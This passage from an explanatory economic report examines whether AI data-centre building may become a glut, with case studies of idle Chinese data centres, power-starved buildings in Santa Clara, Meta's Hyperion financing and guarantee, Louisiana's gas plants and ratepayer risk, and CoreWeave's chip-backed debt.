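The Chinese government had encouraged the construction of data centres. In 2021 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It planned 10 computing hubs in eight regions, partly to bring industry to the poorer west, at a cost of up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion). Local governments joined in because the property market had slumped and they needed something else to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom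 goes bust*. State-owned firms and property speculators built data centres too.

In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many of China's new data centres were empty. She spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Her best-known figure, that up to 80 per cent of the newly built computing resources were unused, came from Chinese news outlets. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* and many others repeated it. The figure is an upper limit, and it refers to computing capacity, not buildings. It isn't clear how the outlets arrived at it.

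An earlier official figure looks even worse but is less relevant to AI. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a report by the State Information Centre, a body under China's planning agency, which put the use of central processing units in privately held servers at less than 5 per cent. Those are ordinary processors, not GPUs, and companies' own servers are often idle in most countries.

### Why the customers didn't come

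Many of the builders knew little about AI. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, blamed the trouble on inexperienced companies that had followed the trend, TechSpot reported. The builders often chose remote sites with cheap land and power. Such sites suit training, because a training run lasts for weeks and no user is waiting for an answer. But demand was moving to inference, which customers wanted done close to the big cities.

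Distance alone is a weak explanation. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot. The cost of a fast connection may have mattered more. In China Securities Journal (2026), Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang said that the yearly rent for such a link, which could once exceed a million yuan, had fallen to 200,000–300,000 yuan. Customers can now combine chips in different regions more cheaply, which should help the remote sites.

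The chips were often a worse problem than the location. American export rules led builders to buy weaker Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, or a mixture. Thousands of chips must work together to train a large model, and Nvidia's need different software from Huawei's. A data centre could therefore have plenty of computing power on paper and still be of little use to a developer.

Rents support this explanation. TechSpot put the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s at 75,000 yuan, down from about 180,000. That works out at $1.77 per chip per hour, only slightly below what American customers paid on one-year contracts at the time. If four-fifths of China's new capacity had been as good as an H100, the rent would probably have fallen much further. Even so, some operators shut their data centres because running them would have lost money.

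The Star reported in October 2024 that experts were warning of a glut in China and that data centres were idle for lack of demand. DeepSeek's R1 came out three months later, so it can't have started the glut. A Sixth Tone opinion piece still treats R1 as the turning point because it matched a leading OpenAI model with much less computing. If R1 had started the glut, China would be a direct precedent for Cuban's forecast.

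It may well have made the problem worse, though, by giving Chinese companies less reason to train their own models. Only about a tenth of the 144 companies that had registered language models with the regulator in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training, according to *Economic Observer* figures cited by Sixth Tone. Most of the others were adapting existing models, typically DeepSeek's. Something similar could happen in the United States if Cuban was right in April that only three or four developers will survive. The survivors might gain all the users, but the industry would no longer need the chips that the failed developers had used for training.

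### What officials did, and idle capacity in 2026

The planning agency reviewed the sector in 2025 and stopped local authorities from paying for small computing centres. New projects needed evidence that they would reach a minimum level of use and had customers under contract, Tom's Hardware reported. Developers had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The industry ministry began work on a national platform that would pool unused computing power and sell it across the country. In Zhengzhou, a new data centre reportedly gave local technology firms vouchers for free computing.

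The planning agency also set a target of having at least 60 per cent of the country's data centres online by the end of the year. Such a low target suggests officials thought the problem was serious.

Many Chinese data centres were still idle in 2026. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026), published in May by an Australian think tank that is often critical of China, blamed rivalry between governments, speculation and infrastructure that did not fit together. In June Dagong, a Chinese credit rating agency, also described low utilisation, with temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness. Neither gave a figure for how much capacity was idle. The industry ministry's April figure, reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), measures how much AI computing China has installed, not how much of it is in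 use.

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has faced the kind of shortage Dagong mentioned. Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June that Tencent had never had quite enough computing power and that chip supply was limiting the growth in tokens. The company spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital projects in 2025, which was less than planned because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent 31.9 billion yuan, about 60 per cent more than its quarterly average in 2025.

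Tencent needs large, well-connected clusters of good chips, and a half-empty data centre with mismatched chips in a distant province is a poor substitute. A glut in America might likewise start with badly sited or outdated data centres while Microsoft and Amazon were still short of capacity, and national totals would be slow to show it.

### Two finished buildings in Santa Clara

A lack of electricity does not explain why the Chinese data centres are idle. After touring the country's AI industry, the founder of Tech Buzz China, a media company, told Fortune (2025) that people there regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". In much of the United States, power is the main problem for data centres.

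Santa Clara, a Silicon Valley city of 130,000 people, is Nvidia's home town. It has nearly 60 data centres, largely because the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, charges much less than the region's main supplier, according to KQED's *Santa Clara, California’s Capital of Data Centers, Weighs More Regulations*. Bloomberg's *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, November 2025) described two large buildings there that might stay empty for years.

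Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centres around the world, applied in 2019 to build one of the two buildings. It has four floors and 430,000 square feet (40,000 square metres). Stack Infrastructure owns the other, which has 551,000 square feet, and sought planning approval for it in 2021. Blue Owl, the investment firm that Cuban seems to have named when he talked about private credit, bought Stack in 2025. Each building is meant to supply 48 megawatts to its computers. Their combined 96 megawatts is about a fifth of the 484 megawatts that the property broker CBRE counted in Silicon Valley in June 2025, but about a tenth of a single one-gigawatt AI campus. Buildings like these mostly serve nearby customers who need fast responses, rather than developers training the largest models.

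An empty shell wastes much less money than an idle data centre full of chips. Digital Realty said its finished American data centres cost about $13.3 million per megawatt on average, with the shell accounting for 20–25 per cent. At that rate, the shell of a 48-megawatt building costs $130–160 million, or somewhat more at Silicon Valley prices. GovTech's *Silicon Valley’s AI Boom Hits a Wall*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* story from December 2025, found that Digital Realty had not installed any equipment.

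The utility told Bloomberg that a $450 million upgrade was on schedule for completion in 2028. But Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2025), dated six days before Bloomberg's story, gave 2029 for two of the plan's three receiving stations, where power from long-distance lines enters the city's network. The difference is smaller than it looks, because *System Expansion Plan Update* (2026), from July, shows that the last of the new equipment at those two stations should be ready by the end of 2028, with the following months set aside for closing out the work and demolishing the old equipment. The third station and a new transmission line are due in mid-2028, and another line in 2030. The utility can't go much faster, partly because circuit breakers take 89 to 176 weeks to arrive. The programme should double the load the city can supply, according to the City of Santa Clara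 (2026).

The owners hoped to get power earlier. Digital Realty told Bloomberg it was working to secure its full 48 megawatts by the end of 2025, but in December of that year the *Chronicle* reported that the wait could still last years. Stack expected power in 2027. It is unclear whether either building has opened since. Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, lists Stack's building as planned and expects it to start operating in 2028.

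A lack of power may not fully explain why Stack's building stood empty. The company's brochure, Stack Infrastructure (2024), offered 12 megawatts for immediate lease, with the first six available once a customer signed. A year later the building was still empty. Customers may have wanted all 48 megawatts at once, or thought the price too high. Stack would not discuss its leasing.

### "Not just the power"

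Microsoft had the same problem as the Santa Clara landlords on a much larger scale. Satya Nadella said on the *BG2* podcast in late 2025 that his biggest problem was a lack of power, not a glut of computing, and that he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. He was short of "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling connected. Waiting is more expensive for Microsoft than for Digital Realty because a chip with a six-year useful life that spends a year in a warehouse loses a sixth of its time to earn money, and newer chips come out in the meantime.

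Calacanis was thinking of cases like these when he asked Cuban whether power was the problem. Cuban's answer, "not just the power", allows for both buildings that lack power, like those in Santa Clara, and buildings that lack customers, like those in China. A lack of power is a sign of scarcity, as high chip rents are, whereas a lack of customers points to a surplus. An investor therefore learns very little from the number of empty buildings without knowing why each one is empty.

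A breakthrough in efficiency would also affect them in opposite ways. If new chips did four times as much work per watt, Stack's building would become more useful, because its first 12 megawatts could do as much computing as the company had planned to do with 48. In China, the busy data centres could take on more of the work, leaving the idle ones with less chance of finding any.

Data centre space in the United States was still scarce in 2026. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that the country's main markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of the year, of which only 1.4 per cent was vacant. That is about 150 megawatts, not much more than the two Santa Clara buildings were meant to hold. Patrizio (2026), in *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*, gave a similar rate for the continent, and in late November Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over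 new capacity*, reported that customers were taking new space as soon as builders finished it. Vacancy rates show whether space is leased, not whether the computers in it are busy, so any excess space a tenant had leased would not count as vacant until the tenant gave it back.

### Grid delays and local opposition

Santa Clara's wait is long but not unusual. Digital Realty said that three years was typical for most of the country and that places such as Silicon Valley and Northern Virginia took longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Northern Virginia, expected connection times for large sites to grow by one to three years and some waits to reach seven years. In Oregon, Amazon complained that a utility had not given it enough power for four data centres.

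Local opposition has also become a limit on data centre construction. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, the most on record, according to Benzinga figures in the Star-Telegram's *Mark Cuban has strong words on AI companies and job losses*. That is nearly a fifth of what four of the hyperscalers plan to spend this year, though the projects would presumably have taken several years to build. The total also combines projects that were stopped with those that will only open late. In a Gallup survey in May, 71 per cent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre near them, citing power and water use, noise, and higher utility bills.

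Even places that earn a lot from data centres are becoming less welcoming to them. Santa Clara earned about $35 million from data centres last year, almost a tenth of its general fund, but in October its council told staff to prepare stricter rules on air pollution and water use for new ones. *Model or Cautionary Tale?* (Mojadad, 2026) reports that residents of neighbouring San José increasingly want a moratorium. State legislators were advancing several bills to regulate data centres in August, while technology companies and utilities spent millions on lobbying, according to *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* (Holtzclaw, 2026).

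A company that loses in one town can try the next, so local opposition may affect where data centres are built more than how many are built. Companies could also avoid it by building on federal land. According to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*, 17 of the 35 proposals are for whole campuses. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. DCD reported that a Virginia senator proposed a three-year ban in October, though it may not become law.

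### Could the opposition prevent a glut?

Cuban thinks the anger is really about AI and the wealth it is creating for a few people. In his June post he called data centres a "proxy" for it and told the AI companies to ask affected towns what they need and then pay for it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI* that Cuban warned the companies they would "fall far far short of the capacity you need" if they didn't win over ordinary working people. A month later Cuban told Calacanis that the hostility could be "protecting them".

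His wording is unclear. He may have meant that opponents were saving the companies from building too much, or that a shortage protects companies that already own data centres because new rivals can't get permission to build. The first reading fits better with his forecast of a surplus. It also makes the June and July remarks compatible, since companies could be short of capacity now and still be glad, after a breakthrough, that they had not built more.

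The earlier elasticity example shows how this could work. Companies had tripled their capacity, and with an elasticity of 1, a third of it was idle. If grid delays and local opposition had limited them to doubling it, every data centre would have been in use. With an elasticity of 0.7, half would still have been idle, but the companies would have spent far less on empty buildings.

Delays don't protect against overbuilding unless they also make projects smaller or fewer. Shortages keep prices high, which encourages companies to order more, and the late projects could then open together after demand has slowed. Utilities are meanwhile building lines and substations for them, and other electricity customers may have to pay for that equipment if the data centres don't use it. Long waits also strengthen Cuban's objection to planning 10 or 20 years ahead. Digital Realty applied to build in Santa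 Clara in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and may not have full power until 2028. After the same wait, a company that applied in 2026 would open its data centre in 2035, at a size it chose during the 2026 shortage.

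## Meta's Hyperion data centre and who pays if it empties

Meta is building one of the largest data centres in the world in Richland Parish, a farming county of about 20,000 people in north-eastern Louisiana. It announced the project, Hyperion, in December 2024 at a cost of $10 billion. By October 2025 the plan was for about 2 gigawatts at $27 billion, and in July 2026 Meta raised it to 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion (Quartz, 2026). The $40 billion increase in WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) is measured from the original $10 billion. Five gigawatts is almost half the capacity that CBRE counted in all the main American data centre markets in the first half of 2026.

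These prices leave out most of the chips. The $27 billion covers only the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. A blog post by findvalue23, in *Study*, estimates that the Nvidia chips for one gigawatt cost $35–42 billion, so chips for 5 gigawatts would add $175–210 billion.

### How Meta raised the money

Meta did not want to own the whole site or borrow for it directly. According to Meta (2025), it put the land and the unfinished construction into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash for 80 per cent of it. Meta kept 20 per cent and received about $3 billion. Each side agreed to pay its share of the $27 billion as construction went on.

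Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its share through Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it). In October 2025 Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds. They pay 6.581 per cent interest, and Beignet will repay them gradually until 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026). Beignet borrowed more than Blue Owl's share of the building costs, presumably because it also has to pay about $1.8 billion a year in interest before any rent comes in.

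The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of the bonds. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. According to CRE Daily, the bonds were trading above 110 cents on the dollar within weeks, and the deal included only $2.5 billion of equity. If the equity figure is right, Blue Owl had borrowed much of its $7 billion too.

Meta will rent the finished buildings from the joint venture on four-year leases that start in 2029, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Bisnow noted that hyperscalers usually sign for at least ten years. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put the rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

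Lenders would not normally put $27 billion into buildings that their only tenant could leave after four years. Meta therefore gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the site is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions hold,

payment = guaranteed value − market value of the site

with no payment if the site is worth more than the guaranteed value. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Bidding for the debt became heated largely because of this promise, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

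The guarantee covers the first 16 years, while the bonds run for 20 years, as long as the leases could last. The gap is smaller than it seems because if Meta renews for the last time in 2045, it will owe rent until 2049, when Beignet makes its final payment on the bonds.

Meta pays extra for the right to leave Hyperion. findvalue23 compared Beignet's interest rate with the 5.44 per cent on Meta's own bonds due in 2053, and on $27.3 billion the difference is about $310 million a year at the start.

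### Whether the guarantee is a debt

Meta does not count Beignet's bonds as its own debt, and it has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. American accounting rules would require Meta to include the joint venture in its accounts if it controlled the decisions that most affect the venture's results. Meta excludes the venture because it concluded that the most important of these decisions are finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it does not control. Those decisions would mostly come up if Meta left.

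Meta's auditor, EY, approved this treatment but called it "especially challenging" to assess, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). The two largest credit rating agencies disagree about the treatment. S&P, which rated Beignet's bonds A+, does not add the guarantee to Meta's debt because an independent appraisal valued the site well above the guaranteed sum. Moody's warned in February 2026 that such deals could materially weaken the hyperscalers' credit, and counted $969 billion of lease commitments across five of those companies.

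S&P's reasoning is sound for a single site that loses its tenant in a healthy market. It is much weaker for the future Cuban described, in which Meta would leave because AI needed fewer data centres, and other possible tenants would need fewer too. The site's appraised value would then fall just when Meta had to pay the difference.

In July 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that such partnerships let the company reconsider its needs every four years, and that the value of the backstop falls over time. She was confident that Meta would make good use of the computing power it was building in 2026 and 2027, but said the outlook was less clear from 2028 on (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026)). Hyperion's leases start in 2029. Li also said that others had offered to rent Meta's computing power for several times what it had cost, though those offers reflect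 the shortage of 2026.

### If Meta left in 2033

Suppose Meta lets all its leases end after the first four years. Neither the repayment schedule nor the guaranteed value for 2033 is public, so this example uses assumed numbers:

- Beignet still owes $24 billion, which is about what would remain if it repaid the bonds in equal yearly instalments from 2029.
- The guaranteed value has fallen to $25 billion. MTS cites an analysis by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who found that it always stays above the outstanding debt.
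- The site is worth $8 billion, less than a third of what it cost.
- Meta has put $5.4 billion into its stake, a fifth of the $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds have put in $2.5 billion that they did not borrow.
- The conditions for a guarantee payment hold, and bondholders get their money before either owner.

Meta pays $17 billion under the guarantee, and selling the site raises another $8 billion, for a total of $25 billion. Bondholders get their $24 billion, and the owners divide the remaining $1 billion, with $800 million going to Blue Owl's funds and $200 million to Meta. The second column shows what would happen without the guarantee.

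| | Loss with the guarantee | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $22.2bn | $5.4bn |
| Bondholders | none | $16bn |
| Blue Owl's funds | $1.7bn | $2.5bn |

The total loss is $23.9 billion with or without the guarantee, but the guarantee moves most of it from the bondholders to Meta's shareholders. Cuban expected private funds to lose the most, but at Hyperion Meta would lose far more than the funds, unless it could not pay what it guaranteed. Meta is a public company that many Americans own through their pensions.

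Meta could probably afford the guarantee payment. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $13 billion on revenue of $64.6 billion, according to Meta (2026), so the payment would take about four months of profit. But that profit was already 37 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Meta might have to make similar payments elsewhere at the same time. It announced another partnership, with BlackRock, in July.

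The table leaves out the rent from the first four years. If bond payments were $2.5 billion a year, about $600 million of the rent would be left over each year. Blue Owl's share of that could roughly cancel its loss, so its investors would get their money back but earn almost nothing. The Information has reported that investors want to withdraw from Blue Owl's other funds, which would make a bad result especially damaging. A bondholder who had paid 110 cents on the dollar could also lose some of that premium if Beignet repaid the bonds early at face value.

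Meta might not leave even if it no longer needed the site. Staying four more years at the same rent would cost about $12 billion, compared with $17 billion to leave at once, and the guaranteed value would be lower at the end. Meta could hope that the market would recover by then, or sublet the space if its leases allow it. The bondholders would keep getting paid even if much of the data centre was unused.

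### What an empty data centre is worth

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which gives a starting point for valuing the parts. Meta's accounts are roughly consistent with this. At the end of March 2026, Meta had spent $106 billion on servers and network equipment still on its books, $59 billion on buildings and $3.7 billion on land, excluding projects under construction. Those figures cover the whole company, including its offices. The table divides the remaining third using common rules of thumb for data centre construction, so the smaller shares are approximate.

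| Part | Share of full cost | What an owner could salvage in a glut |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 67% | Easy to move, but ageing, and other owners would be selling too |
| Power equipment and grid connection | 14% | Useful to a factory or another data centre; some transformers and generators could be sold |
| Building shell | 8% | Usable as a warehouse or factory, if anyone nearby needs one |
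| Cooling | 6% | Little, except to another data centre |
| Interior fittings and other work | 5% | Little |
| Land | under 1% | Roughly the price of farmland |

The chips matter less to Hyperion's lenders because the joint venture does not own them, and Meta could move them to another site if it left. The lenders are relying on the assets that make up the other third of the cost, which last longer than the chips but are almost impossible to move.

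Power is the most valuable part of an empty data centre while companies wait years for grid connections. In 2009 Google bought a closed paper mill in Hamina, Finland, and turned it into a data centre, using the mill's seawater tunnel for cooling. More recently, Core Scientific converted bitcoin mines in the United States to hold AI chips because the sites already had large supplies of electricity. But both companies wanted the sites for computing. If AI needed much less power everywhere, a grid connection would be worth less too, and an owner would have to look for a factory that used a lot of electricity.

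Most data centres from the dot-com boom remained data centres and were useful again within a few years, but too late for the people who had paid for them. Exodus Communications, one of the largest operators, filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The British company Cable & Wireless agreed to buy most of its business in a deal worth up to $850 million, then put its own American operation into bankruptcy two years later. In 2004 a smaller rival, Savvis, bought that operation for about $155 million. Savvis was worth about $2.5 billion when the telephone company CenturyLink bought it in 2011, though by then it owned much more than the old Exodus sites.

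An old telephone building in Manhattan is closer to what Cuban had in mind. The New York Telephone Company built it in 1929 and filled its floors with switching equipment. Electronic switches later needed much less space, and Verizon, the company's successor, sold the upper floors. Developers turned them into luxury flats called Walker Tower, while Verizon kept equipment on the floors below. Better technology emptied the space, as Cuban expects to happen with AI, but the building was in one of the most expensive cities in the world.

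Pickleball would suit a small data centre near a city better than Hyperion. In Stamford, Connecticut, one operator fitted 28 courts into about 80,000 square feet of a former department store. At that density, Hyperion's original 4 million square feet would hold 1,400 courts, enough for more than a quarter of the parish's residents to play doubles at once. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts the expanded campus at nearly 10 million square feet, which would hold about 3,500 courts.

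Suppose, very generously, that sports tenants brought in $15 per square foot a year across the original buildings. That would be $60 million, or 2 per cent of Meta's rent. A buyer wanting a 10 per cent return would pay about $600 million for the site, and Meta's guarantee payment in the earlier example would rise from $17 billion to $24.4 billion. The joke is therefore fair about how little the buildings would be worth without computing, but it is more likely that another data centre company would buy them cheaply or that they would stand empty.

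### Gas plants that could outlast the customer

Someone also has to pay for the power stations. In August 2025 Louisiana's utility regulator approved three gas plants, with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts and an expected cost of $3.2 billion, for Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, to supply Hyperion. In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more, adding 5.2 gigawatts, along with up to 2.5 gigawatts of solar power and batteries. The ten gas plants would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) projects that the data centre will draw about four times as much power as New Orleans at its peak.

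A regulated utility recovers the cost of a plant, plus a profit, from its customers over the plant's life. Meta's original contract runs for 15 years, but a gas plant usually lasts 30 or more. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years and Meta leaves when its contract ends, $1.6 billion would be left to recover, or about $1,450 for each of Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers, before interest and profit. If the other seven plants cost as much per gigawatt and came with the same terms, the total left to recover would be about $5.3 billion.

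That is an upper estimate of the harm, because the plants would still make electricity, which Entergy could use to replace old plants or supply new factories. The amount at risk is the difference between what customers would still owe and what the plants would be worth to them. But *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the plants was already over budget while Entergy was preparing to ask the regulator to approve the next seven.

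Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* that Entergy forecast $2.65 billion in benefits for its other customers from the enlarged project, and that Meta would fund the seven plants. Whether Meta pays for them at the start or through its bills matters a great deal, because other customers carry the risk only if Meta could leave with part of the cost unpaid. Gallinaro (2026) reported in *Entergy* that Laura Beauchamp, an Entergy vice-president, defended the project in August.

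Arbaje (2026) argued in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* that secrecy about the project made it harder to judge the risk to customers. Arbaje (2026) reported in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* that by October opponents were challenging the project in court over its undisclosed energy needs, the promised jobs and billions of dollars in possible electricity costs.

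In December Meta moved some way towards them. *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that Meta would cover another $331 million of power costs under a proposed settlement, including $238 million towards a plant at Westlake. The $238 million would come from Laidley, which Mckendry calls a Meta subsidiary but findvalue23 describes as the company through which the joint venture will own Hyperion. If findvalue23 is right, customers need to know whether Meta itself has promised to pay Entergy, or only a company whose sole tenant can leave in 2033.

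### What data centres do to electricity prices

Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit funded largely by utilities, studied American electricity prices and data centre capacity from 2015 to 2024. They found that each doubling of capacity lowered average retail prices by 3.5 per cent, or about 6 per cent when they looked at whole states, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*.

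The explanation is that much of an electricity bill pays for things whose cost does not depend on how much power people use, such as power stations and lines. With fixed costs *F*, sales of *Q* kilowatt-hours and a fuel cost of *v* per kilowatt-hour,

price = *F*/*Q* + *v*

A large new customer increases *Q*, and the price falls if *F* rises by a smaller proportion. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours and a fuel cost of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour has to charge 15 cents. If a data centre adds 5 billion kilowatt-hours of sales and the utility spends another $300 million a year on plants to serve it, the price falls to 13.7 cents. If the data centre then closes, the utility still has the larger fixed costs but only its old customers, and the price rises to 18 cents.

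Asa Watten, who co-wrote the study, warned Rogelberg that if utilities build for data centres that never arrive, they will be "spreading those fixed costs amongst fewer people". A glut, which he was not predicting, could reverse the effect he had measured and leave customers paying more than if the data centres had never come.

The study is also of limited use for Louisiana, because it covers years when data centres were smaller and many utilities had spare capacity, whereas Entergy is building ten plants for one customer. In July 2026 PJM, the largest American grid operator, attributed most of a projected $6.3 billion rise in customers' costs over three years to data centres. A power shortage is therefore already harming households, before any data centre has emptied.

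Electricity customers are an exception to Cuban's claim that a crash would spare most Americans. They have not invested in AI, but they could still have to help pay for a power station, and unlike investors, they have no stake they can sell.

### Tax breaks and the parish

Louisiana attracted Meta partly with a 2024 law that exempts large data centres from sales tax on equipment. The state's rate is 5 per cent, so the exemption would be worth $1.75–2.1 billion per gigawatt at findvalue23's estimate of the cost of chips, and more each time Meta replaced them. Meta might have built elsewhere without the exemption, so this is not necessarily all lost revenue. Because of the exemption, the state would also lose little sales tax from Meta's equipment if the data centre closed.

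Some people near the project are unhappy with the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported when the expansion was announced. Meta has promised more than $1 billion for roads, water and other local infrastructure, and Louisiana businesses have received more than $1.6 billion in contracts. The state expects 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. Most of the construction work will end whether or not AI needs the buildings. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*, described how much the construction was already straining the area.

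The parish would lose 1,000 jobs and whatever property tax or substitute payments it had come to rely on. It would also have to maintain roads and water systems built for a much larger economy. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, local governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing land for a $10 billion factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2017 and mostly never built. Microsoft began buying parts of the site in 2023 and has since put an AI data centre there. Richland Parish, by contrast, would be looking for a new occupant when the companies most likely to want the site already had too many data centres.

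## CoreWeave and the companies that rent out borrowed chips

Hyperion's lenders can fall back on a promise from Meta if the buildings lose their value, but lenders to a neocloud usually have to rely on its customers' contracts and on the chips, which age quickly. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later moved into renting GPUs to AI developers. By the end of September 2026 it owed about $46.9 billion.

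### From contract to loan to chips

CoreWeave first signs a customer, usually an AI developer or a hyperscaler, to a contract for a fixed amount of computing over several years. Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the customer owes the agreed sum whether or not it uses the chips. Such commitments produced 98 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company filing cited in *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

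CoreWeave then borrows against the contract. It typically sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips, and the subsidiary takes out a loan, drawn in stages as the chips arrive. CoreWeave installs the chips, often in a rented data centre, and starts billing the customer. The customer's payments cover the running costs and the loan before CoreWeave takes anything. If all goes well, the company ends up with debt-free chips that it can rent out again.

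Few lenders accepted chips as security before 2023, when a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar lent CoreWeave $2.3 billion. The market has grown quickly since. The law firm Kirkland (2026) advised on a $3.1 billion loan that it described as the first of its type to be publicly syndicated, meaning many investors could buy and trade pieces of it. An $8.5 billion loan earlier in the year had an investment-grade rating, which CoreWeave itself does not have. A loan can be safer than the company that arranges it if the customer behind the contract is financially strong enough.

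CoreWeave also sells ordinary bonds that aren't backed by chips. Bondholders depend on what is left after the subsidiaries have paid their own lenders, so they demand much higher interest. Creditors have a claim on CoreWeave itself for $41.6 billion of its total debt, including the bonds, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If a chip-backed loan carries such a claim, its lender can demand any shortfall from CoreWeave, so a serious loss on one group of chips could hurt the bondholders too.

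### When the contract ends before the loan

Suppose a neocloud borrows $100 million at 8 per cent to buy chips and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments of about $25 million. A customer agrees to rent the chips for $40 million a year for three years. Power, space and staff cost $10 million a year. By the time the contract ends, the market rent for the chips has halved.

| | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4 and 5 |
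|---|---|---|
| Rent | $40m | $20m |
| Running costs | $10m | $10m |
| Loan payment | $25m | $25m |
| Left over | $5m | −$15m |

The company makes $15 million in the first three years and needs $30 million to get through the last two. Even if it has saved everything, it is $15 million short, although every chip is in use for all five years. It still owes about $45 million at the end of year 3, and selling the chips would probably not raise that much, because a buyer could expect them to earn only $10 million a year after running costs.

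A hyperscaler that bought the same chips with its own cash would collect $110 million after running costs over the five years. That is a poor return, about 4 per cent a year, but the hyperscaler has no loan payments to make on the chips and has income from other businesses. The neocloud fails because it pays 8 per cent interest on its loan, while the chips return only about 4 per cent.

With $15 million saved, this neocloud could survive a rent drop of up to 31 per cent. Rents on one-year H100 contracts fell 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, before recovering.

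The length of the contract matters as much as the rent. If the customer had signed for five years, the neocloud would have repaid the loan and kept $25 million, however far rents fell. CoreWeave's average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But the company has also begun to sell more computing on short contracts, which pay better during a shortage, and in the third quarter of 2026 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for those contracts.

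### Revenue, interest and two large customers

CoreWeave's sales are growing extremely fast, and its debt is growing too. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $24.9 billion of debt at the end of March, $7.5 billion of it due within a year. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the total had almost doubled by September. The June debt figure below comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

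| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08bn | $2.58bn | $3.66bn |
| Net interest cost | $0.54bn | $0.64bn | $0.85bn |
| Net loss | $0.74bn | $0.63bn | $0.71bn |
| Free cash flow | −$4.7bn | −$5.7bn | −$7.5bn |
| Debt at end of quarter | $24.9bn | $35.6bn | $46.9bn |

CoreWeave's interest expense was 23% of its revenue in the third quarter. Its operating income, or profit before interest and tax, was $207 million and covered only a quarter of that expense. CoreWeave could still pay because depreciation lowers operating income without using cash, and its operations brought in nearly $2 billion of cash. But customers had paid $2.1 billion more in advance for computing that CoreWeave had yet to supply, so cash flow would look much weaker in a quarter without new advances. A $1.7 billion rise in unpaid customer bills reduced cash flow, though most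 of that money should arrive later.

CoreWeave expects interest expense of $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, which is more than its forecast operating profit even before deducting the cost of paying staff in shares.

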